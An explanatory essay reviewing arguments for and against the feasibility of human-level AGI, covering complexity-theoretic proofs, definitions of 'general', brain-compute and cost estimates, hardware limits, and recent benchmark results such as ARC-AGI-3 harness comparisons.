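The fraction is the probability of choosing a suitable behaviour at random. If 50 out of 1,000 behaviours suit each situation, chance is 5 percent, and a program that behaved suitably 5.1 percent of the time could count as a success. The margin ε(n) may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed number d. Ingenia's probability of succeeding has to meet the same condition, so she doesn't have to succeed on every attempt. Van Rooij and colleagues set this low standard because a task that is hopeless even on such easy terms would be even more hopeless in real life.

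Their proof is a reduction, meaning that they show how anyone who could solve AI-by-Learning quickly could also solve another problem that has no quick solution. The other problem is called Perfect-vs-Chance. It supplies examples (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit, together with a promise that one of two things is true. Either some short, fast program always gets y right from x, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin. The problem is to say which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable. The reduction then goes as follows:

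1. Suppose some fast method M solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance and give its examples to M, treating each x as a situation and each y as a behaviour.
3. Run M several times, test each resulting program on fresh examples, and keep the best one.
4. If that program does noticeably better than chance, answer that a perfect program exists. If it doesn't, answer that none exists, because M would very probably have found something useful.
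5. This procedure solves Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so M does not exist.

A problem is tractable if some method can solve it in a time that stays below a fixed power of the input size n, and intractable otherwise. When n rises from 20 to 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs 125 times as many, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10²⁴ times as many. An intractable problem may still be easy for small n. Results of this kind depend on conjectures such as P ≠ NP, which says roughly that for some problems a computer can check an answer quickly but cannot find one quickly. Most experts believe this, but nobody has proved it.

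Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", impressive in casual use but wrong in exponentially many situations. They extend this conclusion to single abilities such as language and reasoning. They also argue that assembling a mind from separately learned parts would not help, because if that were tractable, the whole task would be tractable too.

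In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Michael Guerzhoy (2024) of the University of Toronto argues that the proof is about a different task. He objects to the step that gives M the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance. Ingenia needs a method that works on human behaviour, but Perfect-vs-Chance can use almost any distribution, and a method that works on human behaviour may fail on distributions that look nothing like it. The reduction works only if M must learn from every distribution that a computer can sample quickly, and the appendix to the original paper does require M to learn whatever the distribution is. With that requirement, the theorem amounts to a result computer scientists have known since the 1980s, that some patterns are easy to compute but too hard to learn.

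Guerzhoy also points out that the proof would work equally well for things computers already do. In 2012 a neural network learned to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection, well. If we replace "human behaviour" with "ImageNet labels" throughout the proof, the mathematics stays the same, and it appears to follow that the network could not have succeeded. A defender could object that ImageNet pictures have a modest size, while the theorem is about what happens as inputs grow, but Guerzhoy's second example avoids this objection. The task is to decide whether a picture's average brightness is below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. This stays easy for pictures of any size, yet the same substitution would "prove" it intractable.

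Van Rooij and colleagues mistakenly infer that one case is hard because the hardest cases are. In the SAT problem, a computer has to decide whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. No known method is fast on every formula, but formulas whose clauses contain at most two variables are easy. Showing that a particular formula is hard requires examining that formula. Van Rooij and colleagues would likewise have to examine human behaviour, which is highly structured. Chess players, for example, mostly make legal moves.

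According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij considers it important that the theorem covers only distributions that a computer can sample in polynomial time. Guerzhoy answers that this restriction excludes too little, because a computer can quickly produce endless strings that no person would ever write. Another way to repair the proof would be to find some part of human behaviour that is as hard to learn as the worst distributions. People can carry out complicated algorithms, and perhaps some of these scramble information so thoroughly that nobody could learn the pattern from examples. But people need pen and paper to do this, and the pattern may become much easier to learn if the training data include their written working. If the data leave out a secret key, prediction may be impossible, but only because the engineer has withheld information that anyone would need to make the prediction. Van Rooij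 and colleagues would have to find a case that is hard to learn and also matters.

If the theorem applied to human behaviour, it would rule out even rough approximations, because the standard for success is barely above chance. Present language models seem to pass that standard easily. Nearly all possible strings of 100 letters are gibberish, so a program that gave a sensible reply one time in ten would do enormously better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues reply that the likeness between programs and people disappears under rigorous testing. But a test that finds differences between a program and a person doesn't show that the program performs at chance, which their conclusion requires. They can fairly say that success at one length cannot refute a claim about growth without limit, though the theorem doesn't specify a length at which success must stop.

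A system can also be wrong in exponentially many situations and still be a good approximation. One hundred bits can describe about 10³⁰ situations. A program that was wrong in one in a million of them would be wrong in about 10²⁴, but its users might rarely notice. How often it fails in practice depends on which situations people encounter, and the theorem doesn't cover that.

The proof also covers only machines that learn from samples of human behaviour and must end up behaving like people. It does not apply to an AGI that does human jobs in its own way.

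Guerzhoy's reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026), a workshop paper from the same year, added an argument from evolution. A physical process on Earth produced beings who talk. If producing such beings is intractable, then either P = NP or we exist through an exponentially unlikely accident, and he would sooner doubt that P ≠ NP. The argument is weaker against the theorem than it may seem, because evolution did not learn from samples of human behaviour. Children do, but evolution has shaped their brains to have strong inductive biases (preferences for some rules over others before seeing any examples). Nobody has proved that engineers cannot give a machine biases that work as well.

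Van Rooij and colleagues also dispute the claim that AGI is inevitable. Their case here is stronger, and Guerzhoy agrees that there is no proof of inevitability. He has not shown, and doesn't claim to have shown, that learning human behaviour is tractable.

### LeCun and Hassabis on the word "general"

LeCun, a Turing Award winner and co-author of the paper by Goldfeder and colleagues, had long disliked the term AGI. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) quotes him as saying that general intelligence does not exist. In a later talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said that his group at Meta used the term "advanced machine intelligence" instead because human intelligence is quite specialised. He made the point more bluntly on a podcast in December 2025, as Sullivan (2025) reported in a Fast Company newsletter on 20 December. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on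 X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect".

The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* covers a disagreement between LeCun and Demis Hassabis. LeCun says that we feel general only because we cannot see what we are unable to do. His example is chess, which people play badly compared with computers because they lack the memory and speed to search through many possible moves. Hassabis answers that LeCun confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepts that any finite system must specialise to some degree, and cites the no-free-lunch theorem. By "general" he means that a system's architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks that human brains and the large models AI companies now build both qualify. He also finds it remarkable that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at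 all.

Much of the disagreement between LeCun and Hassabis is about the word "general". Neither disputes that people can learn medicine, plumbing and chess, or claims that they can learn everything. Goldfeder and colleagues quote Hassabis's definition of AGI as a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". Calling such a system "human-level intelligence" instead would remove LeCun's objection without changing the system being described.

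Wang and Goertzel had already answered this objection in 2007. In response to the doubt that "there is no such thing as general intelligence," they explained that they meant a potential to learn, not an ability to solve everything. Wang now distinguishes four meanings of the "G" in AGI, and LeCun's argument affects each of them differently.

| Meaning of "general" | Example | What LeCun's argument does to it |
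|---|---|---|
| Can solve all problems | None; Wang says no AGI project has had this aim | Refutes it, but nobody holds it |
| Can solve all problems that people can solve | Large language models, according to their supporters | Shows at most that the goal needs another name |
| Can solve all computable problems | AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent | Refutes it as a practical goal; no computer can run AIXI exactly |
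| Can try to solve any problem it can represent | NARS, Wang's own reasoning system | Leaves it alone, because trying doesn't require success |

The last meaning is safe partly because it requires so little, since a system could try every problem and fail at most of them. Critics have some reason to complain about shifting meanings. An essayist at The Hinternet had called AGI impossible because he assumed it must be able to do every intellectual task that people do. He later accepted that it need only be able to learn them. An AGI would not have to know Karakalpak, a Central Asian language, if it could work out the grammar when it encountered the language, as a human linguist might. But he asked why AGI's defenders do not consistently define it this way, and many popular definitions still require performance rather than the ability to learn.

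Goldfeder and colleagues deny that their argument is only about semantics. They say the wrong word for a whole field's goal can do harm, for instance by encouraging researchers to copy people when machines could do valuable things that people cannot. That may be good advice about research, but it doesn't make human-level AGI any less feasible.

There is also a factual disagreement over whether the brain is an approximate Turing machine, as Hassabis describes it. Goldfeder and colleagues call this "far from an obvious fact". Even if he is right, his claim is weaker than it sounds. A person with enough paper can follow any program step by step, but discovering a rule from examples is harder. "Enough data" can also make learning trivial. In the three-plant example, a learner that has seen all three labels has nothing left to guess. Hassabis is therefore describing what a system could learn without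 the practical limits that LeCun has in mind.

On LeCun's side, Goldfeder and colleagues argue that people can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible functions. This is true of any finite system. A memory of k bits can distinguish at most 2ᵏ functions, and there are 2¹⁰²⁴ functions that turn the answers to ten yes-or-no questions into a single yes or no. But this count gives every patternless function the same weight as every useful one, just as the no-free-lunch average does. A learner could miss almost all possible functions and still learn every one that anybody cares about. Experiments are needed to find out how many valuable tasks humans cannot do. Two such tasks are playing chess at a computer's level and echolocation, which Goldfeder and colleagues also mention.

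*Human ≠ AGI* accepts LeCun's premise that human intelligence is specialised but draws the opposite conclusion. If people can learn only some of what is learnable, then a true AGI could do things that no person could. The premise is therefore compatible with machines at or well above human level.

LeCun and Hassabis disagree less about how to build human-level intelligence. In separate remarks at Davos in January 2026, both said that today's large language models are not a path to it (Fortune, 2026).

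## Possible in principle but too hard and too expensive

Between 2015 and 2017, Margaret Boden held that people may lack the ideas or the money to build human-level AGI, even if no theorem rules it out. In the 2016 Oxford University Press interview *On the Singularity, emotions, and computer consciousness*, she saw nothing magical about the brain that would make the project impossible, but called it "too difficult, and also too expensive".

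Boden expected computers to become far more powerful, but she thought AI lacked ideas more than hardware. To her, human-level AI meant a single system in which vision, language, learning, creativity and movement work together, as the founders of AI had intended. She thought this would require a complete theory of human psychology, and that researchers were nowhere near building such a system. She called AGI a "pipe dream" in a 2017 article for Project Syndicate, though she allowed that someone might achieve it one day.

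### Blackberries, puns and animal faces

In *Human-level AI*, the abstract of a 2015 talk in Cambridge, Boden named three obstacles. The first was relevance, the ability to identify the few things one knows that matter in a given situation. Her example was a young man who can pick 30 pounds of blackberries a day and a young woman who can pick 20. A computer asked how much they will pick if they go together answers 50. Adults smile and suggest it may be much less.

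Boden's second obstacle was the lack of a "semantic web", a version of the web that labels the meaning of its pages in a form computers can use. She illustrated a difficulty with language using a joke her granddaughter liked to tell: "What do you call two robbers in an underwear shop? A pair of nickers." ("Nick" is British slang for "steal", and knickers are underpants.) The girl enjoyed the adults' reaction without understanding the joke, and Boden said an AI system could not understand it either. The third obstacle was vision. She said computers recognised animal faces only from the front, but some of her audience objected that Google's and Facebook's systems could already do better.

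Language models can now explain jokes like these. Explaining an old pun proves little, because the model's training data may include an explanation, but in 2022 Google reported that its model PaLM could explain new jokes that were not on the web. The blackberry question is a less clear test than it seems, because 50 is the right answer in a school arithmetic book, and people smile only when they recognise that they are hearing a story about a young couple. A fair test would have to give the computer the same cues.

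In *A.I. Gone Awry* (2006), the computer scientist Peter Kassan had used a cleaner example, a pair of sentences by Terry Winograd. In one, a committee denies a group a parade permit "because they advocated violence", and in the other, "because they feared violence". Changing the verb changes whether "they" means the group or the committee. Kassan thought that working out which is meant might take unlimited knowledge of the world. By 2020, language models could resolve about nine in ten such puzzles in a standard collection.

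Computer vision has also advanced well beyond Boden's description, and models now answer questions about photographs, charts and handwriting. Using vision to guide a robot's hands around an unfamiliar kitchen is harder, which matters for her original goal of a single system that can also move. This progress did not require building the semantic web, because the models learned from ordinary web pages without labels.

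### Whether theory has to come first

Developers built these models using the transformer, a general neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017, and a training method that rewards good predictions. They did this without a complete theory of psychology.

Kassan's article shows why this route once looked hopeless. He estimated that the cerebral cortex has a thousand trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. At one line of code per synapse, a program to simulate the cortex would be 25 million times as long as Microsoft Windows and would contain about 20 trillion errors. He recognized that the program might be short and all the complexity might be in the data, but he called that distinction unimportant. The distinction has turned out to be very important because people have to write programs, but a computer can find the data by training. A programmer can write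 the basic design of a language model in a few hundred lines, and training then sets billions of numbers that nobody has to write or understand.

Attempts to supply the knowledge first did worse. In 1984 Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to type common sense into a computer as explicit statements. According to Kassan, Lenat expected it to contain 30 to 50 percent of "consensus reality" by 1994 and to have human-level breadth and depth of knowledge by 2001. His main co-worker left in 1994 and said in 1995 that people generally viewed the project as a failure.

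Boden's premise is therefore false for much of what she thought required a theory. It was also doubtful as a general principle, since farmers bred better wheat for thousands of years before anyone understood genetics, and brains evolved without anyone understanding them. A defender of Boden can still say that present systems lack exactly the parts that require a theory. Language models need far more text than a child hears, and most don't keep learning from their work after training. Without a theory, developers also have trouble predicting which abilities the next round of training will bring. These are reasons to expect difficulty, but they don't show that only a complete psychology could remove it. Boden's claim that hardware would not be enough without powerful ideas holds up better. The transformer was such an idea, though it was about machine learning rather than human thought.

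The physicist David Deutsch also thinks the missing piece is theoretical. In a 2012 essay, available on the Oxford Martin School's website, he wrote that the field of AGI had made "no progress whatever" in six decades. But he was sure that AGI is possible, because of the principle discussed earlier that a computer can simulate any physical system. He argued that researchers lack a philosophical account of how people create new explanations. In a later talk, as summarised by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, he said that AGI is inevitable but very hard, and that progress in AI is not progress in AGI.

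Ben Goertzel replied to Deutsch in 2012 with more ordinary reasons for the delay. Computers had been too weak, AGI research had received little money, and researchers found it hard to make the parts of a mind work together. Computing power and funding have since grown enormously, and the abilities of AI systems have grown with them. This is rough evidence for his first two reasons, although the companies succeeded with single large networks rather than the combination of different methods he favoured.

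Deutsch can reply that all of this is progress in AI, not AGI. But nobody can use his claim to predict where language models will fail unless he names something a system could do to show that it creates explanations.

### The price of a brain's worth of computation

Boden gave no figures for "too expensive". One way to test the claim is to estimate how much computation a brain does and compare that with how much companies already buy. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP (arithmetic operations) a second is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain. His estimate assumes that someone has already found the right software, which might be very hard to do.

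Carlsmith used four methods, the most direct of which counts signals. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each carries a signal on average once every one to ten seconds, which makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. If a computer needs between 1 and 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP a second. Of the other three methods, one compares parts of the brain with programs that do similar work, one uses the minimum energy physically required to erase information, and one considers how much communication the brain can support. Carlsmith put the probability that matching the brain takes more than 10²¹ FLOP a second at less than 10 percent.

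Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so at the central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a 30-year-old's brain has performed about 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, or 20 times as much. It estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 500 times as much as the brain, to train Grok 4, released in 2025. The table shows how the comparison changes with the estimate for the brain. Its last row uses Kassan's assumptions of at least 10,000 numbers for each synapse and a thousand updates a second.

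| Basis of the estimate | FLOP a second | FLOP in 30 years | Compared with training Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal count, low end | 10¹³ | 10²² | 1/50,000 |
| Carlsmith's central figure | 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 1/500 |
| Signal count, high end | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 1/5 |
| Carlsmith's "unlikely to need more" | 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | 2,000 times |
| Kassan's detailed model of synapses | 10²² | 10³¹ | 20,000 times |

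Kassan's figure is so high because he counted what it takes to reproduce the chemistry of every synapse, whereas Carlsmith asked what it takes to do the same tasks as the brain. This is Rapaport's distinction between emulating a system and simulating its behaviour, and a human-level machine only has to simulate the behaviour.

On the central estimate, raw computation is already affordable. Epoch AI puts the cost of Grok 4's training run at about $490 million, which many governments and large companies could pay. This excludes staff, failed experiments and building the data centre. The training figures are uncertain because companies rarely publish them and Epoch AI infers some from a model's test scores.

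The comparison does not show that 10²⁴ FLOP of training would produce a human-level mind. A newborn's brain already has a structure that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find, and the calculation leaves out the computation that search required. Ajeya Cotra estimated in 2020 that all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history had together performed about 10⁴¹ FLOP, far more than anyone could pay for. Engineers may not have to repeat that search, but nobody knows how much of it they can skip. If 10²⁴ FLOP were enough with any sensible software, GPT-4 would have been human-level at everything in 2023. The 10²⁴ FLOP estimate therefore makes Boden's argument depend less on expense and more on difficulty.

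The cost depends heavily on memory as well as FLOP. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip, performs up to about 10¹⁵ operations a second and rents for around $2 an hour, so a brain's worth of arithmetic would cost about that much. But the chip has only 80 gigabytes of fast memory. If each of 10¹⁵ synapses needs one byte, storing them all takes 12,500 chips, and the rent rises to $25,000 an hour. A human-level program might need much less memory than that, since language models store more facts than any person knows and are much smaller.

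Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, nearly 60,000 times the 5.3 megawatt-hours that a 20-watt brain uses in 30 years. Companies can buy that much electricity, but the comparison suggests that present hardware and methods are far less efficient than physics allows.

### Chips, power, data and money

Training computation for the leading language models has grown about fivefold every year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, developers would reach the table's 10³⁰ FLOP less than five years after Grok 4, though several things could stop them.

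Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips operating worldwide at the end of 2025 were equivalent to 12 to 16 million H100s. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together accounted for 20 to 30 percent of the total, and Google and Meta owned about a third. Running at one-fifth of their maximum speed, all the world's chips would need at least ten years to perform 10³⁰ FLOP. At Carlsmith's central figure, they could run at most 16 million human-level machines at once, even with the right software and enough memory.

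Individual data centres are growing fast. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, counts the runs one site could complete in a month. He expected xAI's Colossus 2 to more than double that figure by the end of 2026, and a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to complete over 225 a month by the end of 2027. Power is the obvious difficulty. On equally efficient chips, a run ten times the size of Grok 4's would use the entire output of a one-gigawatt power station for more than four months.

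Developers have also increased computation by training models for longer, which accounts for about a third of the growth since 2018. They cannot do this indefinitely, because a model that takes years to train is out of date by the time it is finished. Epoch AI says growth could slow after 2027 for this reason, unless developers make up the difference with more chips.

The supply of text is a separate limit. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that developers would use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Developers have responded by training models on material generated by other models, and on problems in areas such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Nobody knows how well this works for skills that are hard to check, such as judging whether a business plan is sensible.

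Money may run out first. Suppose the largest training run costs $490 million in 2025 and the cost grows fivefold each year, while a dollar keeps buying the same amount of computation. The cost reaches about $12 billion in 2027, $61 billion in 2028 and $306 billion in 2029. The largest technology companies plan to spend several hundred billion dollars on data centres and equipment in 2026, but that has to cover all their work, including serving existing customers. If a dollar bought 40 percent more computation each year, the cost would reach $300 billion only about a year later. Growth at the present rate will therefore probably end around 2030, unless AI earns enough to justify more spending than any industry has ever attempted. Whether that is too early for AGI depends on how much computation AGI needs, and the range in the table spans nine powers of ten, so either answer is possible.

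### Dettmers and Fu on the limits of hardware

Tim Dettmers of Carnegie Mellon University believes the limit is much closer. He made his name with quantization, which stores a network's numbers in fewer bits so that it fits on cheaper hardware (Dettmers, 2026, *My Journey Towards Coding Agents*). In his December 2025 essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, he complained that people discuss AGI as if computation were an abstract idea, when it is a physical process.

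A chip has to bring numbers from memory to the place where it does arithmetic on them. Smaller transistors make the arithmetic much more efficient. They help less with moving the numbers, because the resources this takes rise with the square of the distance. The effect is already visible in caches, the small memories close to the processor. The larger caches use the same technology as the smallest one but are slower because they are farther away. Dettmers says that engineers could easily build a chip that performs 10¹⁹ operations a second, but its memory could not supply numbers fast enough to sustain that speed.

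He adds that steady progress in any field requires exponentially growing resources. Language models follow a similar pattern. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2020 that prediction error fell in proportion to C^(−0.05), where C is the amount of training computation. Ten times as much computation reduced the error by about 11 percent, and halving it would take about a million (2²⁰) times as much. Developers could afford this for years because chips also improved exponentially. According to Dettmers, performance per dollar stopped improving much around 2018, and manufacturers have since relied on one-off gains, such as faster memory and storing numbers in 16, then 8, then 4 bits. He thinks these gains are nearly exhausted and that the transformer is close to the best possible design for physical hardware, so he expects "maybe one, maybe two more years" of scaling.

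Dan Fu, of the University of California San Diego and Together AI, answered a week later. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his case. Leading training runs use only about 20 percent of their chips' theoretical computing capacity, and chips that answer users' questions often use less than 10 percent. Better software and 4-bit training could put some of the unused capacity to work. Current models also don't yet reflect what the latest hardware makes possible, because developers trained them on older hardware, and clusters of more than 100,000 of the latest chips had barely come into use.

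Some of this unused capacity is real. SemiAnalysis' *Model FLOPs utilization* describes a case in which software changes raised a chip's output on a new model 110-fold in 26 days, though from a very poor start. It also explains that utilisation is naturally low when a model is writing an answer, because the chip has to wait for data from memory, and Dettmers would agree. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) say in *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* that Nvidia's 4-bit format now supports training at close to 16-bit accuracy. However, their article is on the website of Nvidia, which sells the chips, and Dettmers had already counted 4-bit numbers as the last of the one-off gains.

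By Fu's numbers, the possible gains are also limited. Raising utilisation from 20 to 100 percent, which nobody expects to achieve, would multiply useful computation by five, equal to one year's growth at the recent rate. If 4-bit arithmetic gave another factor of four, the two together would equal less than two years' growth. Fu has good reason to say that progress need not stop in 2026, but longer-term progress would require new designs, bigger clusters or better ways of learning.

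Dettmers' experience suggests that better methods can greatly improve AI. When he began working on programs that repair software, a small open model solved almost none of the problems in a standard test. It often misspelled the names of functions it looked up, so he added a search that found the nearest match, and the model solved 7 percent. Further fixes to the surrounding software raised that to 24 percent, close to the much larger GPT-4o's 25 percent. His later project began with 32 chips. He also observes that small Chinese companies have built models near the frontier with few resources. If so, spending on chips does not reliably predict how far AI can advance.

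More fundamentally, the physical argument does not show that human-level intelligence is beyond the reach of machines. The human brain is a physical system, and it produces that intelligence on 20 watts. Dettmers claims that the brain has reached its limit because a pregnant woman could not supply a larger one with enough energy. Even if that is true, a data centre has no such constraint. He gives reasons to think that today's chips running today's designs will stop improving quickly, and he may be right that an intelligence far above ours could not improve itself without limit, but neither point rules out machines reaching the human level.

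His conclusion depends partly on his definition of true AGI, which must also do physical work. He says robots will have limited impact because data about the physical world is too expensive to collect. Many definitions of AGI cover only cognitive tasks, and his argument about robots does not apply to those. In their January 2026 debate on The MAD Podcast, *The End of GPU Scaling?*, the two men agreed that usefulness matters more than the label, and Dettmers urged listeners to use AI agents or be left behind.

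### LeCun's objection to language models

Yann LeCun thinks more computation would not help much, because language models are the wrong kind of system. He argues that they have no model of how the physical world works, no lasting memory and little ability to plan. He would rather train systems on video and have them predict an abstract description of what will happen next instead of every word or pixel.

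One of LeCun's arguments is that text cannot contain enough information to produce human-level intelligence. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry 20 megabytes a second, the child has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes alone. A large language model trained on 10¹³ tokens (words or pieces of words) of about two bytes each has received 2 × 10¹³ bytes, about one-fiftieth as much.

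But most visual data is repetitive, since a room looks much the same from one second to the next. People blind from birth also become fully intelligent without any of this data. LeCun replies that repetition is useful because it gives a learner patterns to discover, and that blind children learn through touch and movement. These are fair points, but they weaken the calculation, which was supposed to show that the number of bytes itself matters.

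He has also argued that errors accumulate. If a model has a probability e of going wrong at each token, and never recovers, the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is (1 − e)ⁿ. With e at one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens is right 37 percent of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens almost never. The formula is correct only for a model that cannot notice and correct its mistakes. Since 2024 developers have trained models to work through problems at length and check their steps. These models usually do better on hard problems when they write more, although the formula predicts that they would do worse.

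LeCun's most specific prediction, made in January 2022, was that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because no text explains this. Within about a year, language models were answering questions about this correctly. Like Boden's pun, the fact looked impossible to learn from text because nobody would bother to write it down.

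People who expect scaling to continue conclude from such cases that it has been unwise to bet against larger neural networks. They also point out that developers now have several ways to use extra computation. They can train a bigger model on more text, train it further by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, or let it work longer on each question. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Bob McGrew, formerly head of research at OpenAI, says that companies paused the first method because the newer ones gave better returns, and that they will go back to it when the returns from the newer methods fall to the same level as those from the first.

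A run of failed predictions is a good reason to distrust the next one of the same kind, but it does not prove that every obstacle will be overcome. Learning continuously from a few examples and acting skilfully in the physical world are different in kind from recalling unstated facts, and nobody has shown that more of the present training will produce these abilities. The term "language model" now covers much more than it did when LeCun began his criticism. Leading systems take in images, use other software and learn partly by trial and error. If their successors learn from video and keep a memory of their work, gradual changes to language models could produce a human-level machine, and LeCun would still be right that text prediction alone was not enough.

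## How close present systems are to human level

Some people think the argument over feasibility is over because someone has already built an AGI. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said people might one day date the creation of AGI to about that time, and perhaps to that model. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, then announced that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

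### What to settle before looking at a score

Whether a machine has reached human level depends on the definition, the people it is compared with, the tasks and the test conditions. Someone who chooses these after seeing the scores can reach either conclusion. They could use advanced mathematics to argue that the machine has reached human level, or use remembering what somebody said last week to argue that it hasn't.

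The conditions are the easiest of the four to overlook. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* warns that testers can overrate or underrate a test-taker. Clever Hans, a horse, seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unspoken cues from people. A test-taker can also look stupid only because the procedure is unfamiliar. The table shows what four definitions of AGI specify and what they leave to the tester.

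| Definition | People to compare with | Tasks | What the tester still has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | "Humans", with no group named | Most economically valuable work | Who counts as the human worker, and how much help the machine may have |
| Morris and colleagues | Skilled adults, ranked by percentile | A wide range of non-physical tasks | Which tasks, and how many |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult | Ten cognitive abilities | Whether the machine may wait for instructions |
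| ARC Prize, following Chollet | Anyone able to learn the skill | Any skill a person can acquire | What the machine may remember between steps |

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) compares definitions by how well they settle such matters. It praises Hendrycks and colleagues' definition for naming its comparison group precisely, but notes that it doesn't say whether performing when prompted is enough. A machine could pass every test it is given and still never start work on its own.

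### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games that the ARC Prize Foundation designed to test how well a machine learns something new. Players get no instructions, so they must experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score was 62.7 percent in one set of runs and 99.9 percent in another.

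The two sets of runs used different harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test. A harness shows the model the current state of the game, passes the model's move back to the game, and controls how much of the earlier play the model can see on the next turn. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it decides to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories so that they fit in the model's context window.

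| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model works through a problem before it acts, hardly matters with the Provider Adapter. Astra scored 96.7 percent even with no reasoning effort, which, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes, is 34 points above its best Standard score. On games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs were also more than three times as fast and used about half as many tokens. This suggests that Astra could work out the games with either harness, but that in the Standard harness it kept losing what it had worked out.

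An earlier model had the same trouble. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could retain its reasoning and condense its history.

The Standard harness is the right one for comparing companies, because it treats all their models alike. Many news reports, including TNW's, compare Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, but Sol got its score with the Standard harness, with which Astra scored 62.7 percent. For comparing models with people, the Provider Adapter seems at least as fair, since human players also remember their earlier moves. ARC Prize nevertheless believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. This view has some merit, because a person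 who had to rely on written notes would soon learn to write better ones.

ARC Prize's human comparison group was about 500 members of the public, not selected for puzzle skill. The human baseline for each level was the median number of actions among the players who finished. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had wrongly predicted that machines would continue to need many more actions than people.

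The action count covers only a player's experience inside the game. Chollet's definition also accounts for what the learner already knows and has practised, and Astra had far more training than any human player. The result therefore shows that Astra, once trained, picks up new games quickly, but not that it learned as efficiently during training as a person does during childhood.

ARC Prize also tried a harness in which Astra could write and run its own programs. In a maze with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. The human players had no such tools, so their results aren't directly comparable with those runs.

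Even so, ARC Prize says it is "not claiming that it is AGI". It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, whereas the games have fixed rules and definite goals and always respond to the same move in the same way. The games can reveal a gap between a machine and people, but passing them closes only that gap. The computer scientist Toby Walsh says in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* (2026) that the games measure one specific part of intelligence, and that there will probably never be a single test for AGI. ARC Prize said when it launched the games that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not change its standard after Astra succeeded.

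### Ten abilities and a zero

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tests directly for breadth. It adapts ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human cognition, which psychologists derived from about a century of testing people and working out which mental abilities vary together. Each ability has a weight of 10 percent. A machine that can do everything on the list scores 100 percent and counts as an AGI.

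| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
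| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

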